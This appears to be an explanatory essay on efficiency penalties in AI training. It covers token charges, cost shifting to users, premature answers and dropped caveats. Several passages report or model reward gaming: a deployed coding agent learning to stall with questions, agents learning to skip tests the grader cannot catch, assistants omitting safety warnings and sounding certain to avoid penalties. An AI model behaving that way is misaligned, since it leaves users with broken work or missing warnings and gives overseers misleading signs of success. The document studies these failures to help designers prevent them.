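Gao and colleagues didn't use this update in practice because it needs carefully tuned step sizes and more time than a training run allows. They replaced it with a rule for each problem. If the model got at least 80% of its previous attempts at the problem right, they lowered the maximum length for that problem. Otherwise, they reset the maximum to its starting value of 16,000 tokens.

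Each cut to the token limit equals the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median correct answer. Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens and the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts, with correct answers that have a median length of 3,500 tokens and a longest length of 6,000. The next limit is 16,000 − 2,500 = 13,500 tokens. If the model later succeeds in only six of eight attempts, the limit returns to 16,000. With this rule, a small model's answers became 65% shorter and its accuracy rose by 15%, averaged over five benchmarks.

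Setting the floor separately for each problem matters. Suppose a designer instead requires only that success average at least 65% across conversations, using the three policies from the earlier example. The way to meet this floor with the fewest questions is to use the one-question policy in five of every six conversations and the five-question policy in the sixth, for an average of 1.7 questions. Most users then get an assistant that succeeds only 60% of the time. With real tasks, an assistant could meet an average floor by doing well on easy requests and giving up early on hard ones. A floor for each problem prevents this because training then puts no pressure on the model to be brief on problems it still gets wrong.

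A floor on success is only as reliable as the score used to measure it. Once an assistant reaches the floor, it gains nothing from further accuracy, so if a lenient judge counts 75% of good conversations and some bad ones as successes, training will reduce user effort and tokens in conversations that were already failing the user.

### Charging only successful conversations

A simpler way to protect success is to charge for cost only when the user's task gets done. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) designs its length penalty mainly for correct answers that run too long. One of the rules that Lamb and colleagues tested shrinks the reward for a success, much as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* does, but only past the limit. A success within the limit earns 1, and one beyond it earns

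e^(−2 × (cost / limit − 1))

A success at one and a half times the limit earns a reward of 0.37, and one at twice the limit earns 0.14. Failures earn 0, so even a success far over the limit scores higher than a failure.

Under two of the simpler rules, going over the limit earned either 0, the same as any failure, or −1. Agents solved more tasks within the limit under the 0 rule, but the −1 rule generally produced the agents that kept to their limits most often. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the −1 rule made agents hesitant near the limit and led them to give up there on tasks they could have finished.

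If the reward applies the effort penalty only to successful conversations, it doesn't discourage the assistant from wasting the user's time in failed ones. An assistant that asks nine questions and then fails earns the same 0 as one that admits after the first question that it can't help, although the second user has lost far less time. A cap enforced at run time would at least limit the number of questions a user has to answer in a failed conversation.

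## When a penalty on one side moves work to the other

Whether a designer uses a weight or a limit, training reduces only the burdens that the designer counts. An assistant can often lower a counted burden by raising an uncounted one, which is called cost shifting. The risk is greatest with a one-sided penalty, which counts one party's effort and ignores the other's.

### How people divide the effort

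In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, under which the two partners in a conversation try to minimize the work they do together, from the first mention of a thing until both accept that the listener has understood. A speaker who puts more effort into the first phrase usually has less to fix afterwards. Earlier theories assumed that speakers look for the shortest phrase that identifies what they mean.

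They tested this with eight pairs of students, who sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One student had to get the other to put the figures in the right order, and each pair did this six times. In the first round, one student described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth, the student just called it "the ice skater". The average description fell from 41 words to 8, and the describer's turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about 1.

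The short label worked because the pair had already agreed on the long description. An assistant that loses reward for every token has an incentive to start with the short label and leave the user to ask what it means.

Sometimes a short first try is best for both the user and the assistant. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that speakers may not know enough to predict what a listener will accept, so they try something and let the listener correct it. An assistant that can't tell which kind of summary a user wants is in the same position. A short reply that the user has to correct counts as shifting work only if it increases the user's work overall.

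People don't reliably minimize joint effort either. Davies (2006), in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, studied recorded conversations in which one person describes a route on a map and the other draws it on a map with some different landmarks. Saying "go to the left past the burnt cottage" without asking whether the partner's map has a cottage saves a question but risks a longer exchange to fix a misunderstanding. Speakers often took such risks, and conversations with more of them produced worse routes. Davies concludes that speakers mostly minimize their own effort, sometimes in ways that hurt the task. Pairs did better when both partners put in similar effort (a rank correlation of 0.82), while total effort didn't predict success, so one partner's extra work apparently couldn't make up for the other's lack of it.

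A person who describes something too briefly has to spend time clearing up the misunderstanding. But an assistant trained with a penalty only on its own tokens loses no reward for the minutes the user spends typing a correction.

### A cheaper reply that takes longer

Suppose a user asks how to get a refund for a canceled flight. Reply A is 600 tokens long and answers the question fully. Reply B is 200 tokens but misses a detail of the user's case, so the user types a 60-word correction and the assistant answers it in 200 more tokens. The table uses the earlier assumptions that a token is three quarters of a word and that the user reads 238 words per minute and composes 19. The penalty is 0.0005 per assistant token, the weight Wu and colleagues used for code and math.

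| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant tokens | 600 | 400 |
| Charge | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Seconds reading | 113 | 76 |
| Seconds typing | 0 | 189 |
| Total seconds | 113 | 265 |

If both conversations succeed, B scores 0.10 higher, although it takes the user more than twice as long. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and computing is priced at Composer 2.5's rate, B saves the operator a twentieth of a cent and costs the user an extra $1.26 in time. B is quicker only for users who compose messages faster than about 95 words per minute.

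Starting with a 200-token reply saves this user time on average if fewer than a third of such replies need correcting. But under the token charge, starting short scores higher even if every reply needs correcting, so training gives the assistant no incentive to learn which requests need the longer answer.

The example also leaves out the effort it takes the user to notice that B is wrong. If the user misses the error, the conversation ends after 200 tokens with a penalty of only 0.10. A lenient judge might then count the conversation as a success, which would put B 0.20 ahead of A.

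Cursor's length penalty for Composer 2 is one-sided because it leaves out the developer's typing and checking. In Cursor's internal benchmark, built from its engineers' real coding sessions, the median task changes 181 lines of code. If the agent adds a sentence on how it tested those lines, the penalty increases, but the penalty doesn't count the time a developer spends checking them without that sentence. Cursor also rewards good communication and coding style, which may offset some of this.

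Cursor has seen work move to users in a deployed product, although the cause was a penalty on edits, not on length. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training an earlier Composer on real users' reactions, with part of the reward depending on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Many requests do need a question, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from continuing to ask. It edited less and less until the team noticed and changed the reward.

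### Charging only for the user's effort

Penalizing only the user's effort moves work to the assistant, in the form of hidden drafts, reviews and guesses. Designers often want this because computing is much cheaper than a person's time, but the extra computing still costs money and causes delay.

The memory-guided review of proposed questions that Zhang and colleagues tested is one example. Review and record-keeping add an average of 1.8 model calls and about 15,000 tokens to a session and prevent about 0.15 questions, or roughly 100,000 tokens for each question avoided. At $2.50 per million tokens, each avoided question costs 25 cents, the value of 30 seconds of the user's time. The true cost is probably lower, because the model reads much of this text rather than writing it, and reading usually costs less. Still, a penalty that counts only the user's effort would favor the review even if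 it took ten times as many tokens.

Guessing is harder to penalize. The assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained predicts the user's replies, so it can catch a mistake that is evident from the conversation, such as ignoring a format the user asked for. But they warn that when only the user has the missing information, the prediction is a guess, and revising based on it makes the assistant overconfident. For example, an assistant can't find out whether the user wants twin beds by redrafting a hotel booking.

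An assistant may also stop asking questions altogether. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three GPT models finished 23% of shopping sessions without asking the shopper anything when the review rule wrongly blocked useful questions, compared with 7% after the researchers revised the rule. If the assistant never asks, the shopper may have to return the product, and a penalty on effort during the conversation doesn't count the effort of returning it.

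### Cost and repair in recorded sessions

Imai and colleagues examined how this work is divided in finished sessions. Most of their data comes from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), in which real users worked with AI agents on travel plans, data tables and the related-work sections of research papers. Imai and colleagues added 42 sessions in which students used GPT-5.1 to analyze chat logs and produce a chart. They used a language model to grade each result and the weighted token cost to measure effort.

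The seventyfold difference in cost mentioned earlier was among travel plans with the top grade, whose costs ranged from 854 to 60,324. Some trips presumably needed more planning than others, so not all of the difference is waste. The relationship between cost and quality also varied by task.

| Task | Rank correlation between cost and quality |
|---|---|
| Related-work section | +0.55 |
| Travel plan | +0.27 |
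| Data table | −0.13 |
| Chart | −0.48 |

Longer interaction correlated with better related-work sections and worse charts, so a single penalty on length would discourage exchanges that may be improving the related-work sections. But the correlations don't show that length caused either result. People who care more about a text may work on it longer and also end up with a better one, and students may have had long sessions because their code kept failing.

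Imai and colleagues then compared the most and least productive quarters of the sessions, using their score of quality minus cost. A probe is a question that clarifies or redirects the work, and a repair is a user's attempt to fix a misunderstanding.

| | Most productive quarter | Least productive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent turns that probe | 44% | 27% |
| Agent probes per session | 1.81 | 1.81 |
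| User repairs per session | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| User clarifications per session | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| User follow-ups per session | 3.05 | 6.02 |

In the first 30% of a session, agents in the productive group probed in 48% of their turns, compared with 31% in the other group. Imai and colleagues recommend that agents clarify the request before acting, so that users have less to repair later.

The evidence for that advice is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Agents asked the same number of probing questions in both groups, and the share differs because the productive sessions had about half as many turns. Short sessions are also more likely to count as productive because low cost is half of the score. The difference in repairs is more informative, because users made nearly three quarters fewer repairs in the productive sessions, which is more than the difference in length can explain. But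 an easy request may need little repair whatever the agent asks, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment is needed to settle the matter.

When Zeng and colleagues encouraged their assistant to ask more clarifying questions, its task score fell in math, coding and writing. This suggests that asking more questions isn't enough, but they used simulated users and a small model, so the result may not carry over to people.

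Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of their sessions with real users, and lapses in the agent's awareness of the situation in 40%. Even so, users preferred the best collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data tables and 66% for related-work sections. The agents used models from 2024, and newer ones probably communicate better. The comparison still shows that people's involvement can be worth the effort, so designers shouldn't try to eliminate it.

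### How efficiently people and models share information

Replacing one long reply with several short ones saves work only if the exchange is efficient. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MT-PingEval* with games in which two copies of a model each have private information. In one game, the first player sees a photograph and the second must pick it out of a set of six. Each player may use 128 tokens in total, split evenly over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never make the players do worse, because they could always cut their two-turn messages into pieces.

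In most games, the five models did no better with more turns, and in the two image-picking games all of them did worse. The main problem was that they stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the 16 turns allowed in the photograph game, on average. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

In an earlier study, people playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. The two players together used about 60 words per conversation, while the models typically used up to 50 tokens each. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit, raced against a clock and chose among more photographs. The researchers also counted people's speech in words, each worth about 1.3 model tokens, so the difference in length may be small.

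People's speech was also less dense. Nearly nine in ten of their conversations contained an "okay", an "um" or something similar. People scored 25 for lexical density (roughly, how much of the text carries new content), while the models scored 40 to 70. A token penalty encourages an assistant to pack more content into fewer words, which the models already did more than people. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that people do better because they keep to the goal and know what to share, what to ask and when to commit to an answer. A length penalty doesn't directly teach these skills.

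### Counting both sides

One remedy is to count the user's effort and the assistant's together, but the result depends on how much weight each gets. The table shows the refund example counted four ways, with the 60-word correction taken as 80 tokens.

| What the penalty counts | Reply A | Reply B | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tokens | 600 | 400 | B |
| All tokens equally | 600 | 480 | B |
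| User tokens plus half of assistant tokens | 300 | 280 | B |
| Estimated seconds of user time | 113 | 265 | A |

Two of these methods count both sides but can still favor B, the reply that wastes the user's time. A has the lower penalty only if a typed token counts at least 2.5 times as much as a read one. The weighted token cost counts it twice as much, so it favors B, while the assumed speeds imply a ratio of about 12.5. Zeng and colleagues' formula, which adds a charge for each user message, favors A with their settings for math and B with their settings for coding. With their settings for writing, the two are almost tied.

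Full two-sided accounting would also include hidden work, which requires a common unit such as money. The 60-word correction takes $1.58 of the user's time, enough to pay for more than 600,000 hidden tokens, but generating that many at 100 tokens per second would take an hour and three quarters. If the user is waiting, and a second of waiting is as bad as a second of typing, the assistant can generate only about 19,000 hidden tokens to avoid the correction before the user would have been better off making it.

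### Charging for corrections

A designer can add a separate charge each time the user has to correct the assistant. In the refund example, any charge above 0.10 per correction gives A the higher score. The charge also accounts for some of the effort that token counts don't measure, since a user who writes a correction has already noticed a problem and worked out what went wrong.

The designer then needs a way to recognize corrections. Imai and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label repairs, clarifications and similar acts. Its labels matched people's with an F1 score of 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement), while two people matched each other at 0.76. That is good enough for comparing groups of sessions, but individual rewards would often be wrong. Corrections are also hard to distinguish from changes of mind. A researcher who reads a draft and decides to cover a second line of work isn't fixing the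 assistant's mistake, and a reward that treats this as a correction would penalize the kind of exchange that accompanied better related-work sections.

Users may also stay silent. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners are under pressure to accept what they hear, because objecting can offend the speaker or reveal their own ignorance, and that they sometimes pretend to understand. People may feel less of this pressure with a machine, but a simulated user that accepts replies too readily has the same effect on training. An assistant could then avoid the penalty by sounding certain, which would make users less likely to object.

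Composer's deferred edits suggest another limit. If corrections reduce the reward and questions don't, an assistant can avoid corrections by asking the user to approve every step. The reward therefore needs to penalize questions as well as corrections, and the success score has to reward finishing the job.

### Charging for the work left over

Some of the user's work begins after the last message. A user who gives up on the assistant and rewrites a letter by hand generates no more tokens, so the conversation looks short and low-effort. PPP's effort score covers one such case by giving 0 to a wrong answer when the agent should have asked a question first.

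A company with a deployed product can observe some of this work directly. Jackson and colleagues track whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, training on user reactions made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely, even as responses came 10.3% faster.

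Both measures are indirect. An edit may survive because nobody checked it, or disappear because the developer changed plans, and neither measure includes the time the developer spent on it. Feedback is also slower for bigger jobs. Most users now react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between check-ins. They will then have fewer reactions to train on, though each will be about a complete result.

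Simulated users have no work to do after the conversation, so a designer who trains an assistant with them has to invent some. For example, a second model could take the assistant's last draft and the user's full goal and finish the job. The reward would then include a penalty based on how much the second model had to change. This would catch a missing section, but probably not an hour a real user would spend checking a figure that was already correct.

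Asking real users how much work was left isn't fully reliable either. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial shows that people can lose time to an assistant without noticing. A designer therefore needs to time the work as well as ask users about it.

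## When the assistant skips work to save cost

An assistant can also lower a charge by skipping part of the work without passing it to the user. It might edit a function without reading the code that calls it, hand over a program without running the tests, report a total without checking the sum, or book a table without asking which Friday the user meant. Because the result is often fine anyway, training can turn such omissions into a habit.

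### When skipping a step raises the reward

Suppose a step costs k tokens and the charge is λ per token. Let m be the share of training tasks on which leaving the step out ruins the result, and d the chance that the success score detects the damage. Skipping the step every time earns more than doing it every time if

λk > m × d

Suppose a coding agent spends 2,000 tokens running tests and λ, the penalty per token, is 0.000005, so running the tests lowers its reward by 0.01. Suppose also that 5% of its edits break something the tests would have revealed. If the success score always reflects the breakage, skipping the tests loses 0.05 on average, so the agent gets a higher reward by running them. If the score reflects only a tenth of those breakages, skipping the tests loses 0.005 on average and saves 0.01. The agent then gets a higher reward by never running them, even though 5% of its edits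 are left broken.

Even if the success score is always accurate, an assistant can learn to skip necessary questions when its training tasks are too uniform. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each question subtracts 0.05, and 98% of simulated users who ask for "a table on Friday" want dinner. Guessing dinner lowers the average reward by only 0.02, so the assistant learns not to ask. If it later works for a restaurant where a third of callers want lunch, it will keep booking dinner.

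Ideally, the agent would learn to run tests only on risky edits. But it can learn which edits are risky only from attempts where skipping tests lowered the score, which happens once in 200 attempts in the coding example. GRPO worsens the problem because it magnifies small charges whenever every attempt in a group succeeds.

### What length penalties do to accuracy

Most experiments on this concern mathematics, where a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, including second attempts and checks. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple length penalties can severely hurt accuracy under GRPO-style training. The paper's own method cut tokens by about 60% on simpler problems, such as the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, and by over 20% on harder ones from AIME25, a mathematics competition, while accuracy stayed the same or improved.

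The size of a cut in tokens doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. One length penalty described earlier cut tokens by 77% on an easier benchmark and lowered accuracy there, but on a harder one it cut them by 26% and hardly changed accuracy. Peng and colleagues also made the larger cut on easier problems, but without losing accuracy.

The more a model writes beyond what it needs, the more it can safely cut. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters with a length penalty. On GSM8K, the larger model could still answer correctly with 90% less reasoning, which the paper attributes to the problems being too simple for it. The smaller model's reasoning shrank much less. The paper warns that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers become shorter than a model's capacity allows. A penalty that rewards every further cut, however short the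 answers already are, can push a model past that point. The training problems also came from GSM8K, so the 90% reduction is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

There is less evidence on what the models stop doing. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) used a penalty that weakens on problems the model rarely solves. It reports that the trained models dropped redundant exploration and repetitive verification on familiar problems but remained thorough on hard ones. That would be ideal, but a check is known to be redundant only after it finds nothing. If a second look at the answer corrects a mistake in 2% of cases, a model that never takes one loses 2 percentage points of accuracy, even though the other 98% of checks change nothing.

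Chang and colleagues' penalty, described earlier, applies only to the text a math model writes after reaching its answer. They tried two weights, and the heavier one improved accuracy less, so some of that text was evidently useful.

### Checking a few steps instead of all of them

Mathematics problems can't show whether a token charge makes an agent open fewer files or run fewer tests. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) offers indirect evidence from coding agents, using an extra check on actions such as edits and commands before they take effect. In a preliminary test on 500 real software problems, the agent solved 76.0% at 2.32 times its normal cost with every step checked, and 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost with only 4% of steps checked.

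The finished system in *SWE-VERIFIER* checked 3.43% of steps and raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, while adding 9% to the cost. An agent can therefore skip most checks, as long as something identifies the few that matter. A uniform charge per token doesn't identify them, because it gives the agent the same reason to skip a check before a risky database change as before a spelling correction. The agent can learn to treat the two differently only from the success score. The system chooses its checks while the agent is working, so its results don't show which checks an agent would keep after training with a charge.

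### Answering before the user has finished

In conversation, the skipped step is often asking a clarifying question or waiting for the rest of the request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, mathematics and summaries, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the original request all at once. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the requests had lost little information.

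Laban and colleagues grouped programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. Conversations with a first attempt in the first fifth of their turns averaged 30.9 out of 100, and those with a first attempt in the last fifth averaged 64.4. The researchers suggest that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, which the model keeps even after the user supplies the real ones.

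Part of this difference may come from how Laban and colleagues measured it. A conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly. If they measured timing as a fraction of the conversation's actual length, a first attempt on turn 2 comes 67% of the way through a conversation that succeeds on turn 3, but 33% of the way through one that is still failing on turn 6. First attempts would then seem to come later in successful conversations even if timing had no effect on success. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also notes that earlier research left it unclear whether withholding an answer improves performance.

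Better evidence comes from experiments that change the model's earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations of this kind, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set they rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. The harm therefore came from the content of the earlier replies, not their length. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing a model's earlier replies partly restored its accuracy on mathematics problems revealed piece by piece.

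Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates how many of the conversations contained a harmful reply, since they tried about six replacements per conversation and some failed conversations would have gone better on a second run anyway.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran its experiment, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Li and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the loss varied greatly by model and task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models questions that require combining several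 facts. Revealing each question in stages lowered the models' scores by 17% when they worked from memory and by 11.7% when they could consult retrieved documents.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss for GPT-5.2, whose average over four tasks fell from 91% to 48.5%. When a second model rewrote the conversation as a single complete request, the score rose to 72.6%, recovering more than half of the loss. They argue that early answers are a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with and without those rewards.

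An efficiency term could reduce or increase premature answers, depending on what it counts. A charge per turn discourages the assistant from asking the question that would have prevented a guess. A charge per token across the whole conversation favors a 15-token question over a 600-token draft that the user will reject. Laban and colleagues' results are consistent with a per-token charge helping. They ran each request ten times per model, and the runs with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest on five of the six tasks (55.3 versus 42.5 on programming). However, answers tend to grow with each failed attempt, so failure may also have caused some of the length.

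The exception was a task where the model had to write commands for other software. Runs with the shortest replies scored 41.5 on it, compared with 54.2 for runs with medium-length replies.

### Three causes that look alike

When a short answer is missing a step, a reader can't tell why from the answer alone. The designer may have trained the model with a charge in its reward, someone may have told the model to be brief, or software may have cut the answer off.

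| Cause | Where it acts | How to restore the missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained penalty | In the model itself | Train the model again |
| Instruction to be brief | In the prompt | Remove the instruction |
| Hard cut-off | In the software around the model | Raise the limit |

The mathematics results above concern trained penalties. Laban and colleagues instead tested models as their developers had released them, with no added charge and no request for brevity. The one instruction they tried encouraged questions rather than brevity. They told GPT-4o that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them, and its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also saw GPT-5.4-mini skip asking questions when it reasoned at more than low effort, even though their experiment had no charge for questions.

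Li and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, whether the request was given all at once or revealed gradually. Answers tend to grow longer over a conversation, so the limit might have affected replies to gradually revealed requests more. It probably mattered little, since even the longest answers in Laban and colleagues' charts, summaries of up to about 2,400 characters, would fit within it.

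The experiments described earlier cover all three causes for clarifying questions: PPP's training penalties, the instruction to customer-service agents to ask sparingly, and the caps on those agents' optional requests. The caps came with an instruction that mentioned the limit, so those results don't separate the effect of the cut-off from the effect of the instruction.

A model trained with a length cut-off learns to finish before it, so the cut-off acts as a length penalty. *DLER* (2025) trains mathematics models with a truncation penalty set at 4,000 tokens but lets them write up to 32,000 in testing. If their answers are still short in testing, training is the reason. The scores for wrong and overlong answers also affect what a model learns. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a wrong answer earns 0 and an overlong one earns −1. A model that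 is about to run out of room therefore scores at least one point more by guessing than by running over, even if further work might have solved the problem.

To tell the causes apart, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is charged, then run both with a generous limit, once with an instruction to be brief and once without. If only the charged copy skips the tests when it hasn't been told to be brief, the charge is responsible.

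### Charging only correct answers

Applying a penalty only to correct answers does not reward the model for failing faster. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Short-RL that applies the penalty only to correct answers or turns it off whenever accuracy falls in a batch of training problems.

Peng and colleagues point out a flaw in exempting wrong answers from the length charge. Suppose two of eight attempts at a hard problem are correct, with length charges of 0.1 and 0.3, and the six wrong ones have no charge. If the correct answers were compared only with each other, the shorter would be 0.1 better than average and the longer 0.1 worse. But GRPO averages over the whole group, where the average charge is 0.05. This makes the shorter answer 0.05 worse than average and the longer one 0.25 worse, so the length charge reduces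 the credit that both correct answers receive. The effect is strongest on hard problems, where most attempts fail and learning from the successes matters most. Peng and colleagues avoid it by comparing the lengths of correct answers only with each other.

The correction doesn't stop an agent from skipping checks that rarely change the outcome. An agent that skips the tests and happens to write working code is still correct, and it uses fewer tokens than one that runs them, so among correct answers, training favors the agent that risked skipping the tests.

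Turning the penalty off when accuracy falls has a similar weakness. If the skipped step matters on 2% of tasks, skipping it can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. In a batch of 128 tasks with 80% accuracy, the average typically moves by 3.5 points by chance, so the loss would usually be hard to detect from one batch.

### Charging less on hard tasks

Peng and colleagues also scale the penalty by the group's success rate, as described earlier, and so does *Just Enough Thinking*. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) raises that rate to a power γ, which controls how quickly the penalty on correct answers fades as problems get harder. With γ = 2, correct answers receive 77% of the penalty when seven of eight attempts succeed, and less than 2% when only one does. The penalty on wrong answers doesn't depend on difficulty, and answers cut off at the maximum length always receive the full penalty, so the model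 can't benefit from endless reasoning.

This protects long calculations that the model often gets wrong, but not steps that the success score misses. In the coding example, the score fails to detect nine out of ten broken edits, so nearly every attempt counts as a success and the task looks easy. The agent then faces almost the full charge on the tasks where the score can't detect skipped work.

The success rate is also available only during training, when the model makes several attempts at the same task. After training, the model has to recognize a hard request from its wording. "Change the default date format" looks like a simple edit, but it may break a program in another department that reads those dates.

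### Testing for the skipped step

The most direct remedy is to make the success score depend on the work the assistant might skip. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of changes to make to the same program. For most changes, its tests also check behavior from earlier changes, and the agent gets credit only if every check passes. An agent that adds a feature without finding out what it might break is likely to lose the whole reward for that change.

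Some steps ask the agent to make the program faster. The reward for these steps is c × v, where c is 1 if the outputs are correct, v is 1 if the speedup beats that of a reference solution, and each is otherwise 0. A fast program with a detected error therefore earns nothing. The length factor described earlier works the same way, because it multiplies the task reward.

Tests also miss errors, as two studies cited in *CodeMidas* (2026) found. EvalPlus added tests to existing collections and found wrong programs that the originals had passed. PatchDiff documented incorrect fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems. But a test that is too strict can reject a valid solution that its author didn't think of.

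A designer could instead reward the check directly, but a bonus for running tests would teach an agent to run pointless ones. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) avoids this in training a model to judge whether programs are correct. The model earns an extra 0.10 if it overturns an official verdict of "accepted" by finding an input on which the program fails. In an earlier diagnostic run, the training reward rose while accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, so a rising reward did not prove that the model was judging better. The bonus works because a computer can confirm that the program fails, but no comparable check can confirm that an assistant was right to ask about a customer's budget.

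To keep the assistant asking clarifying questions, the designer can instead vary the simulated users. If four users send the same opening message but want different things, an assistant that always guesses the same meaning fails three of them. Asking then earns more reward than guessing, even after any reasonable penalty for the question. Training must also include some requests that are complete from the start, or the assistant will learn to question everyone. In tests with both vague and complete requests, PPP's agent asked about the vague ones far more often.

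Training an assistant to wait for missing details can also go too far. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) argues that methods for preventing early answers don't suit conversations in which users correct what they said earlier. For example, someone planning a trip may realize their budget is too small only after seeing a draft itinerary. An assistant that withheld the draft until every detail was settled would give them no reason to change the budget.

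## When short answers leave out needed caveats

An assistant can do all the work a task requires and still leave something important out of its message. It may state an uncertain figure as a fact, give a rule without its exception, or describe a procedure without mentioning the dangerous step. It may also answer a question without correcting its false premise.

An efficiency term can easily train a model to drop caveats like these. They use tokens in every conversation, but most users would have been fine without them, and few success scores depend on them. An answer without its caveat also looks complete, so neither a judge nor the user has much reason to object.

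### A 40-token warning

Suppose a user asks how to clean bathroom tiles with bleach, and the answer could include this warning: "Don't use bleach together with other cleaners, especially anything containing ammonia or acid. The mixture gives off toxic gas. If you've already used another product, rinse the surface thoroughly first." The warning is 30 words, or about 40 tokens. Suppose also that it prevents one poisoning for every 20,000 people who read it, and that a poisoning costs the victim the equivalent of $50,000. The warning is then worth $2.50 per conversation. Reading it takes under 8 seconds, which is worth about 6 cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour.

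If the success score checks only whether the instructions would get the tiles clean, including the warning doesn't raise the score. With CollabLLM's weight for code and math, 0.0005 per token, the warning lowers the reward by 0.02, so training favors leaving it out. A much smaller weight could have the same effect, because GRPO magnifies small penalties when every conversation succeeds.

Simulating the poisoning wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the score treated a poisoning as an ordinary failed task, the warning would add an average of only 0.00005 to the score, 1/400 of the penalty for including it. If a success is worth $10, the score would have to count a poisoning as 5,000 failures, or $50,000, which would raise the warning's average benefit to 0.25. The harm would also be rare in training, since even 26,000 conversations, all about bleach, would contain only one or two preventable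 poisonings.

### Asking for a short or narrow answer

The best-known evidence on brevity and false premises concerns instructions, not training. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, partly with questions based on satire and misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one answer described a confidential agreement between France and Italy.

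The researchers gave the models either neutral instructions or concise ones such as "Answer the question briefly", and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Under the concise instructions, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that this happens because a good rebuttal needs more room than a wrong answer. Dora works at Giskard, which built the test, but this explanation is an inference that the experiment didn't check. Lack of room can't be the whole reason, since "No country does; that story is satire" is also short. When a question begins "Which country", asking for a few words may also suggest that the user wants just the name of a country.

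Newer models still have trouble with false premises. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that reasoning models were better at debunking claims the user stated openly, but no better when the user took the claim for granted in a question. The paper reports no new comparison of concise and neutral instructions.

A narrow request can lead a model to leave out a warning, even if the request doesn't mention length. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. When Shin asked for all significant findings, four models almost always reported the life-threatening one. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding 8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%.

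In a follow-up, asking one narrow question about the nodule produced the shortest replies (189 characters on average, compared with 1,770 for an open request) and the most omissions. As Shin added questions and the replies grew, Anthropic's models mentioned the dangerous finding more often, but OpenAI's never did. Longer replies therefore leave room for a warning but don't guarantee one. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade it.

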